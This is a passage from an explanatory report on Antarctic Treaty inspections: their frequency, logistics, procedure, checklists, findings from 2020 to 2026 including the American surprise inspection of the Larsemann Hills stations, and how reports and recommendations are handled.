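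Inspections also overlapped that season because nobody coordinated them. The Australians inspected Jang Bogo and the building site on Inexpressible Island on 5 January 2020, and an American team inspected both that summer. Two independent reports on a site are useful, especially on a new Chinese station, but Mirny and Belgrano II had gone decades without an inspection. The 2017 survey recommended asking states to consider how recently others had inspected a site when planning their own inspections, though each state would still decide for itself where to go.

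Tourist ships are another gap. Between 2004 and 2014, six inspections covered 21 tourist vessels, but the next nine covered none, according to Conde Garrido. In the 2017 survey, France, Germany and ASOC said inspectors had paid tourism little attention.

### How long a typical station waits

The Australian agency counted 76 stations in Antarctica in 2020, 40 open all year and 36 only in summer. From 1963 to early 2020, inspectors made 335 station visits, or about six a year. At that rate, each of the 76 stations would be visited about once every 13 years.

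This rough figure is probably too long for recent decades, when inspections were more frequent. Conde Garrido does not say how many of the 335 visits took place after 2000. But if the 15 solo and 11 joint inspections since then were of average size, they included about 160 visits in 20 years, or eight a year. The average gap between visits to a station would then have been nine or ten years.

A fair estimate for the years before the pandemic is one visit per station every ten to 13 years, though few stations come close to that average. The six most inspected stations received an inspection at least every five years. The other 70 have received 263 visits since 1963, an average of one per station every 15 years.

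Rodolfo Sánchez and Bridgit Njaastad, whom Conde Garrido quotes, wrote in 2014 that inspections normally last less than a day and can give only a superficial picture. They concluded that the system had not worked as regular supervision of stations. They argued that inspectors would have to return to a station to judge whether it had acted on earlier recommendations.

Long gaps between inspections matter more for some violations than for others. A fortification or missile site would take years and many shiploads of material to build, and it would still be there when inspectors came. But a crew could install and remove electronic equipment between two visits ten years apart. Infrequent inspections are therefore much better at catching the large military works that the negotiators of 1959 feared than at catching dual-use equipment.

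### Cost and transport

Press and McGee give logistics as the main reason inspectors rarely visit many stations and have never visited some. Away from the Peninsula, an inspection needs expensive ships and aircraft, and weather can disrupt any plan. In the 2017 survey, France said the obstacles were cost, access to ships and aircraft, and finding time when experts and officials are available. It said the cost comes mostly from transport within Antarctica rather than from flights to it. The survey's report gives no price for an inspection.

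In January and early February 2020, an Australian team travelled 10,000 kilometres to inspect six stations. It drew on Australia's three permanent stations on the continent, two kinds of ski-equipped aircraft, an air force C-17 transport and the ice runway at Wilkins Aerodrome. It also needed help from other countries. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* reports that the team flew through Christchurch to the American station McMurdo and that Italy supported it at Mario Zucchelli. A country without its own aircraft could not have made the trip alone, and a team that relies on its neighbours' stations has to tell them it is coming.

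Inspecting the Peninsula by ship is far easier. In 2005, a joint team from the United Kingdom, Peru and Australia visited 14 stations from the Royal Navy icebreaker Endurance, more than twice as many as Australia reached by aircraft in 2020. This difference largely explains why so many inspectors have gone to the South Shetlands.

Joint inspections let states split the cost of a ship, but the ship still follows its planned route. Argentina and Chile argued in their 2019 report that pooling ships and aircraft lets teams reach distant stations that others seldom inspect. Their own record gives this little support, since their three joint inspections between 2015 and 2019 covered ten stations, all on the Peninsula or the islands near it.

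States could inspect more stations by flying over them. Press and McGee recommend more aerial inspection and new airborne technology, partly to help states that have few ships and planes. States have rarely used their right to inspect from the air. Australia observed two Russian stations this way, Molodezhnaya in 2010 and Leningradskaya in 2011. An overflight may be enough for a station that has been empty for years, but it cannot replace a visit to one with people and equipment inside.

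Cost does not fully explain why some states rarely inspect. Argentina has had people in Antarctica continuously since 1904, and it has 13 stations there and a nearby port, Ushuaia. It inspected one American station in 1965–66 and did not inspect again until 1994–95. Its third inspection came in 2015–16, after officials had spent years building support and had practised by inspecting Argentina's own stations. Few countries could have reached other countries' stations more cheaply, so the long gaps must be due more to priorities than to transport costs.

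The United States has three year-round stations and more people in Antarctica than any other country, according to HSToday's report on the 2020 inspection. Congress provided $700 million for polar research and operations in the 2026 budget, including at least $118 million for Antarctic logistics. Yet American inspections have become less frequent since the Cold War. A State Department note on the 2012 joint inspection with Russia dates the previous American inspection to 2006, and the next one after 2012 was in 2020. CSIS called this a lack of commitment and recommended an American inspection every three to five years.

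### The pandemic and the years since

The inspections of early 2020 ended just before the coronavirus pandemic closed the routes to Antarctica. *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* (Liggett, Frame and colleagues, 2024) reports that many national programmes suspended most of their fieldwork in 2020–21 and did only the work needed to keep their year-round stations running. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders, which cut access to East Antarctica and the Ross Sea, the regions that inspectors already found hardest to reach. Liggett and colleagues warn that the lack of inspections made operations less transparent and may have let environmental shortcuts go unnoticed.

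Inspections recovered more slowly than tourism. Tourist numbers reached a record in 2022–23, but Australia did not inspect again until December 2023, when its observers visited Dumont d'Urville, the nearby station Robert Guillard and the French supply ship L'Astrolabe. Nobody had inspected Robert Guillard or the ship before. Argentina and Chile had intended to continue their joint inspections, but Conde Garrido reported no new ones as of late 2023.

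The United States next inspected stations in January 2026, six years after its previous inspection. A team arrived unannounced at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, Muntean reported. Russia's station there is Progress, so the visit seems to have ended one of the longest waits for an inspection on the 2017 list. The Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima welcomed the American report that May, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

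If these two were the only inspections after February 2020, inspectors made about one station visit a year, compared with roughly eight a year in the previous two decades. At that rate, a typical station would go more than 70 years between visits. A few more inspections would shorten that gap considerably, and a slump that began with a pandemic doesn't reliably predict the long-run rate. But fieldwork and tourism had resumed well before January 2026, so the pandemic can't explain the whole slump.

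China's station on Inexpressible Island, now called Qinling, opened in February 2024. Australian and American inspectors each saw it under construction in 2020, but neither the 2023 nor the 2026 inspection returned to it.

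## How an inspection is carried out

The Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors a right of entry and leaves nearly all of the procedure to the state that sends them. Inspecting states have developed a common routine since 1963, and the American inspection in the Ross Sea region in February 2020 followed most of it. William Muntean, who led the team and wants the United States to inspect more often, described the trip for CSIS four years later. The records of an Australian inspection of French facilities in December 2023 help fill in the steps he skips, such as how the inspected state comments on a draft.

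### Choosing the sites

The Americans picked five sites. Three were stations: South Korea's Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli and the station China was building on Inexpressible Island. The others were a runway Italy was building near Mario Zucchelli and a protected area in Terra Nova Bay (Antarctic Specially Protected Area 161).

The region had changed a great deal since the previous American inspection in 2012. Jang Bogo had opened in 2014, and the runway and the Chinese station were new. The runway interested the United States because it could take flights from New Zealand that have to turn back when bad weather closes McMurdo, 200 miles away. American officials also wanted to be prepared because McMurdo might have to help its neighbours in an emergency. Their scientific interests included Italian marine research and South Korean preparations for an overland route into the interior.

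National security was another reason. Choosing two American allies along with China also made the trip harder to read as an accusation against one government, whether or not the planners intended that.

Inspectors have to follow their own country's environmental law. The US State Department, for example, had to apply for a permit to enter protected areas, and the Federal Register (2019), the American government's official gazette, published the application on 27 December. It covered seven areas for the whole of 2020. Three were on Ross Island, and the others were in Terra Nova Bay, Terre Adélie, Wilkes Land and the South Shetlands. A foreign official who read the notice would have learned that an American team was planning inspections that year, but the areas were too scattered to show much about the team's route.

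### Putting a team together

Four agencies supplied the 2020 team. The State Department and the Coast Guard sent national security experts. The National Science Foundation, which runs the American Antarctic programme, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration sent experts in polar operations, science and the environment. Muntean did not restrict anyone to a single subject, so a biologist who noticed an odd antenna could look into it.

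Australia sent three inspectors in 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections December 2023*. They were an environmental policy adviser, a manager of science planning and a foreign ministry official responsible for Antarctic policy and law. Judging by their job titles, none was a specialist in military or electronic equipment, although their inspections included a ship with a French Navy crew.

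In their 2017 survey, the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States asked governments to describe an ideal team. Norway was reluctant to define one, and the United Kingdom did not want to prescribe who should be on it. Others offered a long list of skills, including treaty law, environmental impacts, logistics, first aid, historic buildings, languages, photography and judging the condition of fuel tanks and sewage systems. The list did not include weapons, radar or satellite communications. Germany added that a small team should be free to concentrate on part of the checklist, which would allow a state to send two engineers to look only at antennas.

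### Preparing for the visit

Inspectors first consult existing records. Besides the exchange system, the Australian team used the French polar institute's website and a database and station catalogue kept by the Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs, an association of the agencies that run the stations. Governments in the 2017 survey also recommended reading earlier inspection reports on the same facility, dividing the work among the team, and drafting an outline of the report before leaving, with room for matters that come up during the inspection.

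Shortly before the Australians sailed, France gave them a completed inspection checklist for its stations, and electronic copies of the supporting documents were ready when they arrived. This saved a great deal of time. But apart from earlier inspection reports, nearly all of these sources contain only what the inspected state chose to record about itself. Inspectors can test those claims on the ground, but they will not learn from the sources what the host left out.

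### Giving notice

Governments are notified before the stations are. In December 2019 the United States sent the other parties the names of its inspectors and their agencies, but not the destinations or purpose of the trip. The length of notice varies. For its 2006 inspection, the U.S. Department of State sent the inspectors' names by diplomatic note about two weeks before departure. In 2023 Australia notified the other Consultative Parties through a treaty secretariat circular on 29 November, a week before its team left Hobart.

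The Americans notified all three stations at once, about 36 hours before they reached Jang Bogo, the first stop, so the other two had more warning. CSIS describes this notice as a customary courtesy that limits disruption to scientific work and reduces the risk of a transport emergency. A station with that much notice could put away documents or switch off a receiver, but it would not have nearly enough time to take down a building or ship heavy equipment off the continent.

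At the other extreme, Australia and France agreed beforehand that Australia would inspect Dumont d'Urville in December 2023 and that France would inspect the Australian station Casey the following February. Each country provided all transport and support for the other's inspectors. The Australian inspectors travelled on a French ship, so the French knew who was coming and when.

The two governments exchanged draft reports only after both inspections were over, so that neither could adjust its findings to match the other's. This was sensible, but inspectors who know that their hosts will soon examine one of their own stations still have a reason to be tactful.

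### On site

The American team travelled on the Polar Star, a Coast Guard icebreaker, and finished in five days, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* (2020), which reprints the State Department's announcement. That is about a day for each site, including travel. Because the team had its own ship, it did not need its hosts to bring it there, and CSIS recommends that future American inspections also use American transport.

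All three stations let the inspectors into every part of their facilities and, by Muntean's account, welcomed them warmly. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* also reports full access for an Australian team that had visited Jang Bogo and the Chinese building site on 5 January.

The Americans found no weapons, explosives or military equipment at any station. They did find military personnel at Mario Zucchelli and Jang Bogo, but Article I allows their use for peaceful purposes. They reported that they "found no violations of Treaty provisions reserving Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes" and described the stations as well managed. For the Chinese site, this conclusion covers only what stood there in February 2020.

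The team's requests to China were mostly practical. The report's main concern was that an emergency at one of the three stations could draw people and equipment away from McMurdo. The team encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its Italian and South Korean neighbours.

It also "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final version of its comprehensive environmental evaluation, the most detailed kind of assessment under the Environmental Protocol. China did so in October 2021, although the construction that the evaluation was meant to assess had begun in 2017. CSIS presents the submission as a result of the inspection, but its account doesn't rule out that China would have finished the paperwork anyway.

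The Australian report describes the inspectors' work in more detail. The team walked through the facilities, watched people at work and talked to staff in English, as agreed beforehand. It also had access to the French documents. The team spent parts of four days at Dumont d'Urville, and visited the nearby Robert Guillard station on the second day and the supply ship L'Astrolabe on the last.

The inspectors lived on board the ship from 6 to 22 December, but they formally inspected it only during a set period while it was resupplying the station. This fits Article VII's limit on inspecting ships. For the rest of the voyage they were France's guests.

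The treaty gives inspectors complete freedom of access, but unoccupied stations are harder to inspect because nobody is there to let them in. In 2011 an Australian team examined Leningradskaya, a Russian station that had been empty since 1991, by making about 20 low passes over it in 50 minutes and taking photographs from the aircraft's rear ramp. The same team found Germany's Gondwana station locked for the season and inspected only the outside, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland*.

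### From draft to Consultative Meeting

After the trip, the inspecting state sends a draft report to the state it inspected. For the 2010 inspections, the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections* describes this step as a chance to check facts and comment. In 2023 Australia sent its draft to France and to Italy, which shares the Robert Guillard station with France. It considered their comments and addressed them "as appropriate" in the final version.

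The inspecting state controls the text of its report. In its comments on the draft, the host can correct a detail such as the capacity of a fuel tank or dispute a conclusion, but it cannot delete a finding. If the inspecting state revises the report in response, other governments may not learn what the draft said.

The inspecting state then submits its report to the Consultative Meeting. The United States planned to present its 2020 report in Helsinki that May, but the pandemic prevented the meeting, and the parties next met in Paris in 2021. Reports normally reach the meeting sooner. According to CSIS's *Governing Antarctica in 2026* (2026), the Americans who inspected stations in January 2026 were due to report in Hiroshima in May. The United States also released its 2020 report to the public, as it has done with its reports since its first inspection.

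The meeting does not vote on whether an inspector was right. Argentina pointed out in the 2017 survey that a report's recommendations reflect only the opinion of the state that wrote them, and Spain and the United States agreed that they are not binding. The United States added that a station's operators may have good reasons to disagree with a visiting team, and limited money to carry out its suggestions.

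Most respondents still wanted some way to track what happens after an inspection. France and the United Kingdom suggested inviting inspected states to report two or three years later on what they had done. Norway proposed a formal review for breaches of the treaty, separate from the handling of ordinary recommendations. This would have been the most important change, because no formal review exists. The survey's final recommendations asked the Consultative Meeting only to discuss how inspected states "may wish to respond".

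### What the checklists cover

Inspectors can use a set of agreed checklists. The United Kingdom, Italy and South Korea drew up three for a joint inspection in 1993, and the Consultative Meeting adopted a common set in Resolution 5 of 1995. Those lists covered stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste disposal sites. In 1996 the parties extended the station list to remote field camps. Resolution 3 of 2010 replaced the set with the revised one that inspectors now use.

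The lists are optional. The 1995 resolution, reproduced in *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, describes them as guidelines that are "not to be used as a questionnaire". Under the resolution, inspectors should also make clear in their reports which information they observed and which they took from documents. This distinction is useful when the host has filled in the form itself, as France did in 2023.

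The 1995 station list has 111 numbered items. The table sorts them by subject, with communications counted among the buildings and services.

| Subject | Items | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, communications, transport, fuel, water, power, medical care, emergencies | 40 | 36% |
| Chemicals, environmental assessment, wildlife, waste, protected areas | 36 | 32% |
| General details, personnel, treaty documents | 21 | 19% |
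| Firearms, explosives, military support | 5 | 5% |
| Tourism and other private visits | 5 | 5% |
| Scientific research | 4 | 4% |

Environmental and logistical items thus make up just over two-thirds of the list. The five items on weapons and military support are:

- "Number, type and purpose of firearms and ammunition"
- "Amount, type and use of explosives"
- "Storage of explosives and method of disposal"
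- "Describe any military support to the station"
- "Details of military equipment held at station"

The checklist has no separate item for military personnel. Inspectors would have to record them under military support, since the equivalent item for ships lists "personnel" as an example. The section on staff covers the total number of people, the number of scientists and the ministries responsible for the station, but not how many of the staff are military. An inspector could complete that section at Mario Zucchelli or Jang Bogo without mentioning the military personnel whom the Americans found there.

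The checklist for stations has a single item on communications, "Communication facilities", and lists antennas under the station's physical description as "Major aerial systems". The research section covers the main scientific programmes, permanent scientific facilities, visiting scientists from other countries, and radioactive isotopes. By comparison, the item on waste disposal methods alone has twelve parts, with separate entries for batteries, fuel drums and treated wood. The checklist for ships is a little more specific about electronics and mentions radar, sonar and satellite positioning equipment, though as aids to navigation.

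An inspector at a satellite ground station could therefore complete the station list accurately without recording which satellites the station tracks or who receives the data. A team with the right expertise would ask about these anyway, but a team that followed the list would spend most of a short visit on fuel, waste and wildlife.

The lists emphasize the environment because the parties adopted them while waiting for the Environmental Protocol to enter into force, and the 1995 resolution gives assessing the Protocol's implementation as one of their uses. The Protocol also contains many specific duties that an inspector can check, such as having a waste management plan, while the peaceful-use rule is a broad prohibition that is hard to break down into separate items.

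In the 2017 survey, most respondents found the lists very useful. France correctly remarked that some items, such as those on telecommunications and medical facilities, went beyond the Protocol. However, telecommunications are among the subjects most relevant to the peaceful-use rule, and Article VII of the treaty covers them. Germany and South Africa asked whether it was time to revise the lists again, and South Africa added that inspectors did not always use them properly.

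### Surprise, language and time

The survey also covered how inspections work in practice. It was run by a working group that the Consultative Meeting set up in 2016, after South Korea presented a paper on how to improve inspections. Nine governments answered, but China and Russia did not. The answers therefore come mostly from governments that already accept inspections as routine, so they are a poor guide to what a reluctant host would agree to.

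The United States and ASOC insisted that states must be able to inspect without prior notice. Australia thought that contacting a station first could be important in some cases, to keep the visit safe, avoid clashes with other work and allow the use of local transport. South Africa was concerned that a team might be unable to get a message through to a station with poor communications, and that nobody there would be available to show the team around.

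Surprise also conflicts with cooperation. The United States said that planning early would let more governments join an inspection, but that a state wanting to arrive unannounced could share only limited information with others. ASOC suggested that a state could invite observers from several countries to inspect its own stations and transport them there. It accepted that this would remove the surprise, but said inspectors would reach places they otherwise could not. The exchange between Australia and France six years later worked much like this, with one guest country at a time.

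Language matters because inspectors depend on conversation with the station's staff. France and the United States wanted at least one member of each team to speak the staff's language. South Africa suggested using an interpreter as an alternative, and Argentina saw joint teams as a way to bring in more languages. The group recommended that states consider language when planning an inspection.

Argentina argued that inspectors have too little time on site to detect environmental damage that builds up over years, and that detecting it requires long-term monitoring. Several governments thought that receiving the completed checklist in advance would give inspectors more time to look around. Argentina and France already filled in the checklists for their own stations, and France and the United States updated theirs every year. The group asked the Consultative Meeting to discuss whether all parties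 should do so.

The question about new technology drew few ideas. Australia said that satellite images could help inspectors plan a visit. ASOC suggested comparing images of a site over several years, including those on Google Earth, and giving inspectors body cameras and drones where these were safe and did not interfere with the station's work. No government proposed replacing visits with images, and the group did not mention drones, cameras or satellites in its recommendations to the Consultative Meeting.

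## What the inspection reports have found

Inspectors write far more about sewage, fuel and waste than about military activity, and nearly all of their criticism is environmental. In recent reports they have covered the peaceful-use rule in a sentence or two, each time concluding that the stations they saw complied with it.

Inspection reports have grown much longer. The American report of 1964 filled eight pages. The US State Department's *United States Antarctic Inspection Team 2006* (2006) has 66 pages on an inspection that lasted from 12 November to 1 December, and Australia's report on six sites in 2020 has more than 70. Most of the growth is probably due to the Environmental Protocol, which gave inspectors many specific duties to check.

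The contents list of the Australian Antarctic Division's report on the 2020 inspections has no heading for military matters at any of the six sites. Its report on the December 2023 inspections has a "Military" section of less than a page in the chapter on the French supply ship L'Astrolabe. The chapter on the French station Dumont d'Urville has no such section, but it has about four pages on waste.

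### Fuel, sewage and abandoned buildings

A joint British, Australian and Peruvian team visited 14 stations in 2005 and reported on fuel storage, sewage and the risk of spills. Later inspectors have repeatedly reported on the same subjects. Stations depend on fuel delivered by ship, and many stand on the small patches of ice-free coast where penguins and seals breed. A leaking tank or an untreated sewage pipe therefore causes pollution close to wildlife.

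In 2014 the United Kingdom and several co-sponsors gave the Consultative Meeting a review of ten years of inspection reports, which the British described three years later in the survey by the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States. The review identified themes that recurred at many stations, and its sponsors proposed that the meeting deal with them systematically. This was sensible, because if inspectors find the same fault at stations run by a dozen governments, advising each government separately is slow.

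Governments disagreed about whether to repeat the review. France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the environmental coalition ASOC thought another one could be useful, and Norway suggested giving the work to the Secretariat. South Africa wanted a review to show which stations needed a return visit. Australia thought the discussion in 2014 was recent enough. ASOC added that reviewers would have to account for rising standards, because a fault that looked like an early difficulty when the Protocol took effect in 1998 would be more serious in 2018.

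A review of reports can only show what inspectors wrote down. The station checklist is mostly about the environment and logistics, so the recurring themes will mostly be about those. If team after team had failed to ask what an antenna was for, nobody would learn its purpose by combining their reports.

The most critical findings in the 2020 Australian report concern Molodezhnaya, a large Russian station in East Antarctica. The inspectors found many disused buildings and installations deteriorating there, and they were concerned about contaminants, waste and stored materials that might be hazardous. They thought the clean-up should be a priority but acknowledged that many countries face very substantial difficulties with their older stations. They were much less critical of the other five sites, which were newer or smaller.

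| Site | Operator | Inspected in 2020 | Main remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang Bogo | South Korea | Morning of 5 January | High standard of waste management, extensive automatic monitoring |
| Inexpressible Island | China | Afternoon of 5 January | Compact temporary facility, some systems not yet installed |
| Gondwana | Germany | 7 January | Good condition, modernised since the Australian inspection of 2011 |
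| Taishan | China | 17 January | Small footprint, renewable power, wastewater treatment planned |
| Molodezhnaya | Russia | 25 January to 2 February | Decaying unused buildings, contaminants, waste |
| Mountain Evening | Belarus | 27 January | High standard of construction, close to starting winter operations |

Dumont d'Urville, which opened in 1956, had problems typical of an old station. The Australian Antarctic Division recommended that France install wastewater treatment, because untreated effluent could harm the wildlife colonies on and around the island. It also recommended that France develop procedures and equipment for fuel and oil spills, a risk the 2005 team had raised elsewhere 18 years earlier. Other recommendations covered renewable energy, removing disused structures and stockpiled waste, and planning for an avian influenza outbreak.

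The inspectors could be very thorough. On board L'Astrolabe, they noticed a non-native plant and recommended that France check whether carrying it into the treaty area complied with French law. The Protocol restricts bringing foreign species to Antarctica, but the inspectors had no rule as specific to apply to the ship's electronics.

### The evidence behind the finding of compliance

The 2020 Australian report covers all six sites in one sentence, which describes the facilities and activities the team observed as "in compliance with the provisions of the Treaty, including with respect to peaceful use" and non-militarisation. The American team that inspected three stations that February reached much the same conclusion. The Australians reported only what they saw during their visits and did not claim to know what went on at other times of the year.

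How much the inspectors saw depended on the site. At Jang Bogo, the station leader met the four inspectors and gave them a presentation, then he and his senior staff accompanied them around the station. They saw the operations room, laboratories, offices, living quarters, medical suite, generators, garages and warehouses. Outside, they looked at the fuel tanks, helipads, vehicles and a launcher for research balloons. They were free to enter every building and area they asked to see, and staff answered all their questions. They finished in a morning and inspected the Chinese site, about 35 kilometres away, that afternoon.

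A tour like this is good evidence that a station has no weapons store, gun position or barracks, because those are hard to hide from people who can walk through the warehouses. It is much weaker evidence about what the station's instruments record and who receives the results, because the inspectors mostly had to rely on what staff told them. The four inspectors were the director of the Australian Antarctic Division, a foreign ministry lawyer, a policy adviser and a field leader, so none was an electronics specialist by job title.

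The team also compared Jang Bogo's buildings and waste systems with South Korea's final environmental evaluation, a detailed document that governments prepare before they build a station, and found that South Korea had followed it closely. For military matters, the inspectors had only the exchange system, where most of the military entries were blank.

At Molodezhnaya, by contrast, bad weather kept the inspectors on the station for nine days. They slept in Russian accommodation and used Russian transport. People who stay that long see a station's routine, visitors and quiet hours, and would be unlikely to miss a large military programme. Yet the report uses the same words for its findings at Molodezhnaya and Jang Bogo, so readers can tell only from the dates that the Molodezhnaya finding rests on far more observation.

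The *Antarctic Inspection Checklists* ask inspectors to identify what they observed themselves, but the 2020 report doesn't always do this. Its chapter on Jang Bogo, for example, begins with a general notice that it draws on both first-hand observation and information from station staff.

That affected one of the few statements in the report that bear directly on military use. The Australians wrote that South Korea used no military personnel to support Jang Bogo's activities. They were probably told this, since they attributed the sentences before and after it to station staff. A few weeks later, American inspectors visited the same station and found military personnel there.

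Both teams may have been right. Military personnel may have arrived between the visits, or the staff may not have counted a doctor or engineer on loan from the armed forces as military support. No violation depended on the answer, because Article I lets military personnel do peaceful work. But the number of soldiers at a station is about the simplest military fact an inspector can establish, and two friendly teams got different answers from a friendly host within weeks of each other. If a team can get this wrong at Jang Bogo, readers should be careful with a similar statement about a station whose operator has something to hide.

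The 2023 inspectors reached an even firmer conclusion about Dumont d'Urville, which they found "operating in full compliance with the Antarctic Treaty". They had better evidence than at most stations because they visited over four days, saw all parts of the main station area, and had France's completed checklist and its supporting documents. They also found that L'Astrolabe's French Navy crew operated the ship in compliance with both the treaty and the Protocol.

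In the same report, Australia advised France to make sure that it entered relevant information about Dumont d'Urville in the exchange system, such as details of military personnel. This advice does not fit well with the word "full", because it suggests that France had left gaps, and failing to declare military personnel is itself a breach of Article VII.

The inspectors apparently judged the buildings and the work done in them, and treated the missing declarations as an administrative matter. Most governments do the same. A station can therefore receive a clean report on peaceful use while its government neglects the one treaty duty that would help inspectors test that finding.

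French inspectors went to Australia's Casey station in February 2024 under the reciprocal arrangement, and the Australians described both inspections as independent and impartial. The arrangement works well between governments that trust each other and already share ships and aircraft, but it is a poor test of how inspections work between rivals. The American inspection of January 2026 was a much better test.

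### The American surprise inspection of January 2026

On 22 January 2026 the State Department announced that an American team had made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, in East Antarctica. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* lists four stations close together there: Australia's Law, India's Bharati, Russia's Progress and China's Zhongshan. The 2017 survey listed Law and Progress among the facilities that nobody had ever inspected.

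The inspection took five days, according to a commentary by DeLaine Mayer, a professor at New York University, for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The State Department worked with several agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. In 2020 the team's security experts had come from the State Department and the Coast Guard, so the Department of Defense's involvement suggests that the US government wanted more military expertise this time.

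In the statement that Muntean quotes, the department described the purpose in general terms, referring to the bans on military activities and mining and to rules on safe station operation and scientific research. Muntean, who led the 2020 inspection, wrote more directly that the visit was meant to answer questions about possible threats to American national security.

Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, made the most specific allegation. He told Newsweek that the administration believed China was militarising some of its bases. He said it also had undeclared members of the People's Liberation Army there, and probably officers of the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. *Pole to Pole*, from Newsweek's China Decoded newsletter, later recalled the conversation and noted that he offered no evidence.

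Inspectors could test only part of this. They could check any soldiers they found at Zhongshan against China's declarations, but soldiers in civilian clothes would be harder to identify. Intelligence officers would be harder still, and would probably introduce themselves as technicians. The duty to declare military personnel would arguably not cover them, since the State Security ministry is not part of the armed forces.

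Other suspicions concerned equipment. In an opinion piece for the American Foreign Policy Council, Gray had written that Chinese military experts helped build a radar site at Zhongshan that could interfere with American satellites. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, cites a report that Zhongshan and three other Chinese stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. A reference station measures satellite signals from a known position so that the system can correct its errors, which helps armed forces as well as ships and field parties.

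One of the other three stations is Taishan, which Australia had inspected on a day trip in January 2020. The inspection summary praised the camp's renewable power, batteries and planned wastewater treatment. If Taishan supports BeiDou, the Australian finding of compliance may still be correct, because the treaty does not ban navigation equipment. But the finding would not reassure a government worried about BeiDou.

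Some evidence also counted against the suspicion of undeclared soldiers. According to AccuWeather's summary of the State Department's report on 2020, the Americans found no military equipment or military support personnel at China's site on Inexpressible Island. But that was a small construction site, so the finding shows little about Zhongshan, which has operated year-round for decades.

Australians visited Zhongshan, Progress and Bharati on 23 January 2020, before the Americans came and on the same trip as Australia's own inspections. They recorded these as official visits rather than inspections, so their report contains no findings on the three stations. Governments with stations in the same area visit each other regularly and may learn as much from these visits as from an inspection, but only an inspection produces a report that goes to every other party.

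The 2026 visit may not have surprised all four of the countries inspected. Mayer reports that Australia and New Zealand provided the logistics, and Australia was one of the four. Its officials almost certainly knew that Americans were on their way to the Larsemann Hills, even if nobody told them why. The Chinese, Indian and Russian stations may well have had no warning. Mayer argues that dependence on allied transport weakens the American right to inspect, because the United States can exercise it only with the goodwill of others.

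China's embassy in Washington responded that Chinese activities in Antarctica were "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System". It had little reason to say anything else, so the denial is not evidence either way.

The public statements about the inspection do not include its findings. The part of the January announcement that Muntean quotes describes the purpose of the visit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in its communiqué on the Hiroshima meeting that May that the parties "welcomed the report". The communiqué named the four countries but gave no conclusions. So the United States delivered a report, and the meeting considered it four months after the visit.

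The tone of these statements suggests that the Americans did not accuse anyone of a serious violation. All 29 Consultative Parties, including China and Russia, attended the meeting, and they would probably not have welcomed a report accusing one of them of basing undeclared troops in Antarctica. Later in the year, Newsweek asked the State Department whether it would inspect more Chinese stations. The department replied that it would use inspections to help verify that all parties "remain in full compliance", which would be odd wording if it had just found a breach.

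Neither piece of evidence is strong. The host government wrote the communiqué and wanted to present a successful meeting, and the department's answer was a stock phrase from a spokesperson. Governments also sometimes prefer to raise sensitive discoveries privately. The inspection does show that rivals can still use the right to inspect each other in a year of bad relations, since American officials reached Chinese and Russian stations and completed their inspection. But it isn't yet evidence that Zhongshan has no military role.

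### Who can read the reports

Most inspection reports become public once the Consultative Meeting has considered them, so governments that rarely inspect, and people outside government, can use and compare them. The disagreement about military personnel at Jang Bogo, for example, is visible only because both Australia and the United States published their findings.

Several governments in the 2017 survey complained that it was hard to look up a station's history in the Secretariat's database of inspections. The working group proposed a system in which a user could select any station and see the date of each inspection, the countries that carried it out and a link to the report. A user could then see at once if a station had not been inspected for 20 years. The group suggested that the system might also cover ships, aircraft and tourist camps.

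An inspection report gives only the inspecting country's view and any reply the host chose to give. In 2020 Australia included details of the comments it received from the countries it had inspected. In 2023 it used comments from France and Italy to revise the text but did not describe them in the introduction. The 2020 practice is better for outside readers because they can see where the host disagreed and judge the dispute for themselves.

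The Consultative Meeting's negotiations are closed, so readers need its record to learn how other governments reacted. The minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out less than a month after it ended, possibly faster than ever before, according to *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released in record time* (Walters, 2026), in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for the change. Quick publication makes it easier for journalists and researchers to ask about an inspection while the people involved still remember it.

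### What happens to the recommendations

Governments do not have to follow inspectors' recommendations, since a report is only one country's opinion. In the final report of its Prague session, the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (2019) described its purpose as "exchanging information, holding consultations" and recommending measures to governments. That purpose does not include ruling on whether a member has complied.

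The inspected government may answer the draft, speak at the meeting or ignore the recommendations. It does not have to report later on what it did. In the 2017 survey, ASOC argued that inspections without follow-up do little to strengthen the Protocol. Norway thought good discussion of the findings at the Consultative Meeting was the most important way to involve all the parties. It also thought follow-up would be particularly useful when several inspections had led to the same recommendation.

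It is hard to tell whether recommendations change anything, partly because inspectors often recommend what the host already intends to do. Australia urged France to "proceed" with planned improvements at Dumont d'Urville and acknowledged that France was already working on many of the problems or had plans to. If France installs a wastewater plant there, nobody will be able to say how much the inspection contributed. Such a recommendation may still help, since officials who run a station can show it to their finance ministry when they ask for money.

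Return visits would be the best way to find out whether inspections lead to improvements. Australia inspected Gondwana in 2011, when the station was locked, and returned in 2020 to find that Germany had modernised it and added renewable power. The inspectors reported the improvements but did not claim that the earlier inspection had prompted them. Few stations get a second visit from the same country within a decade, and Molodezhnaya went 37 years between inspections on the ground.

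Advice carries more weight when several inspectors give it and the meeting takes it up. American inspectors in 2020 and Australian inspectors in 2023 both urged better use of the information exchange system, and the Hiroshima meeting adopted a resolution on the subject in May 2026. According to the Japanese communiqué, a working group on information exchange prepared the discussion, so the inspections may have had little to do with the resolution. Although all 29 Consultative Parties agreed to it, the resolution is only a recommendation.

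## Why no military violation has ever been formally found

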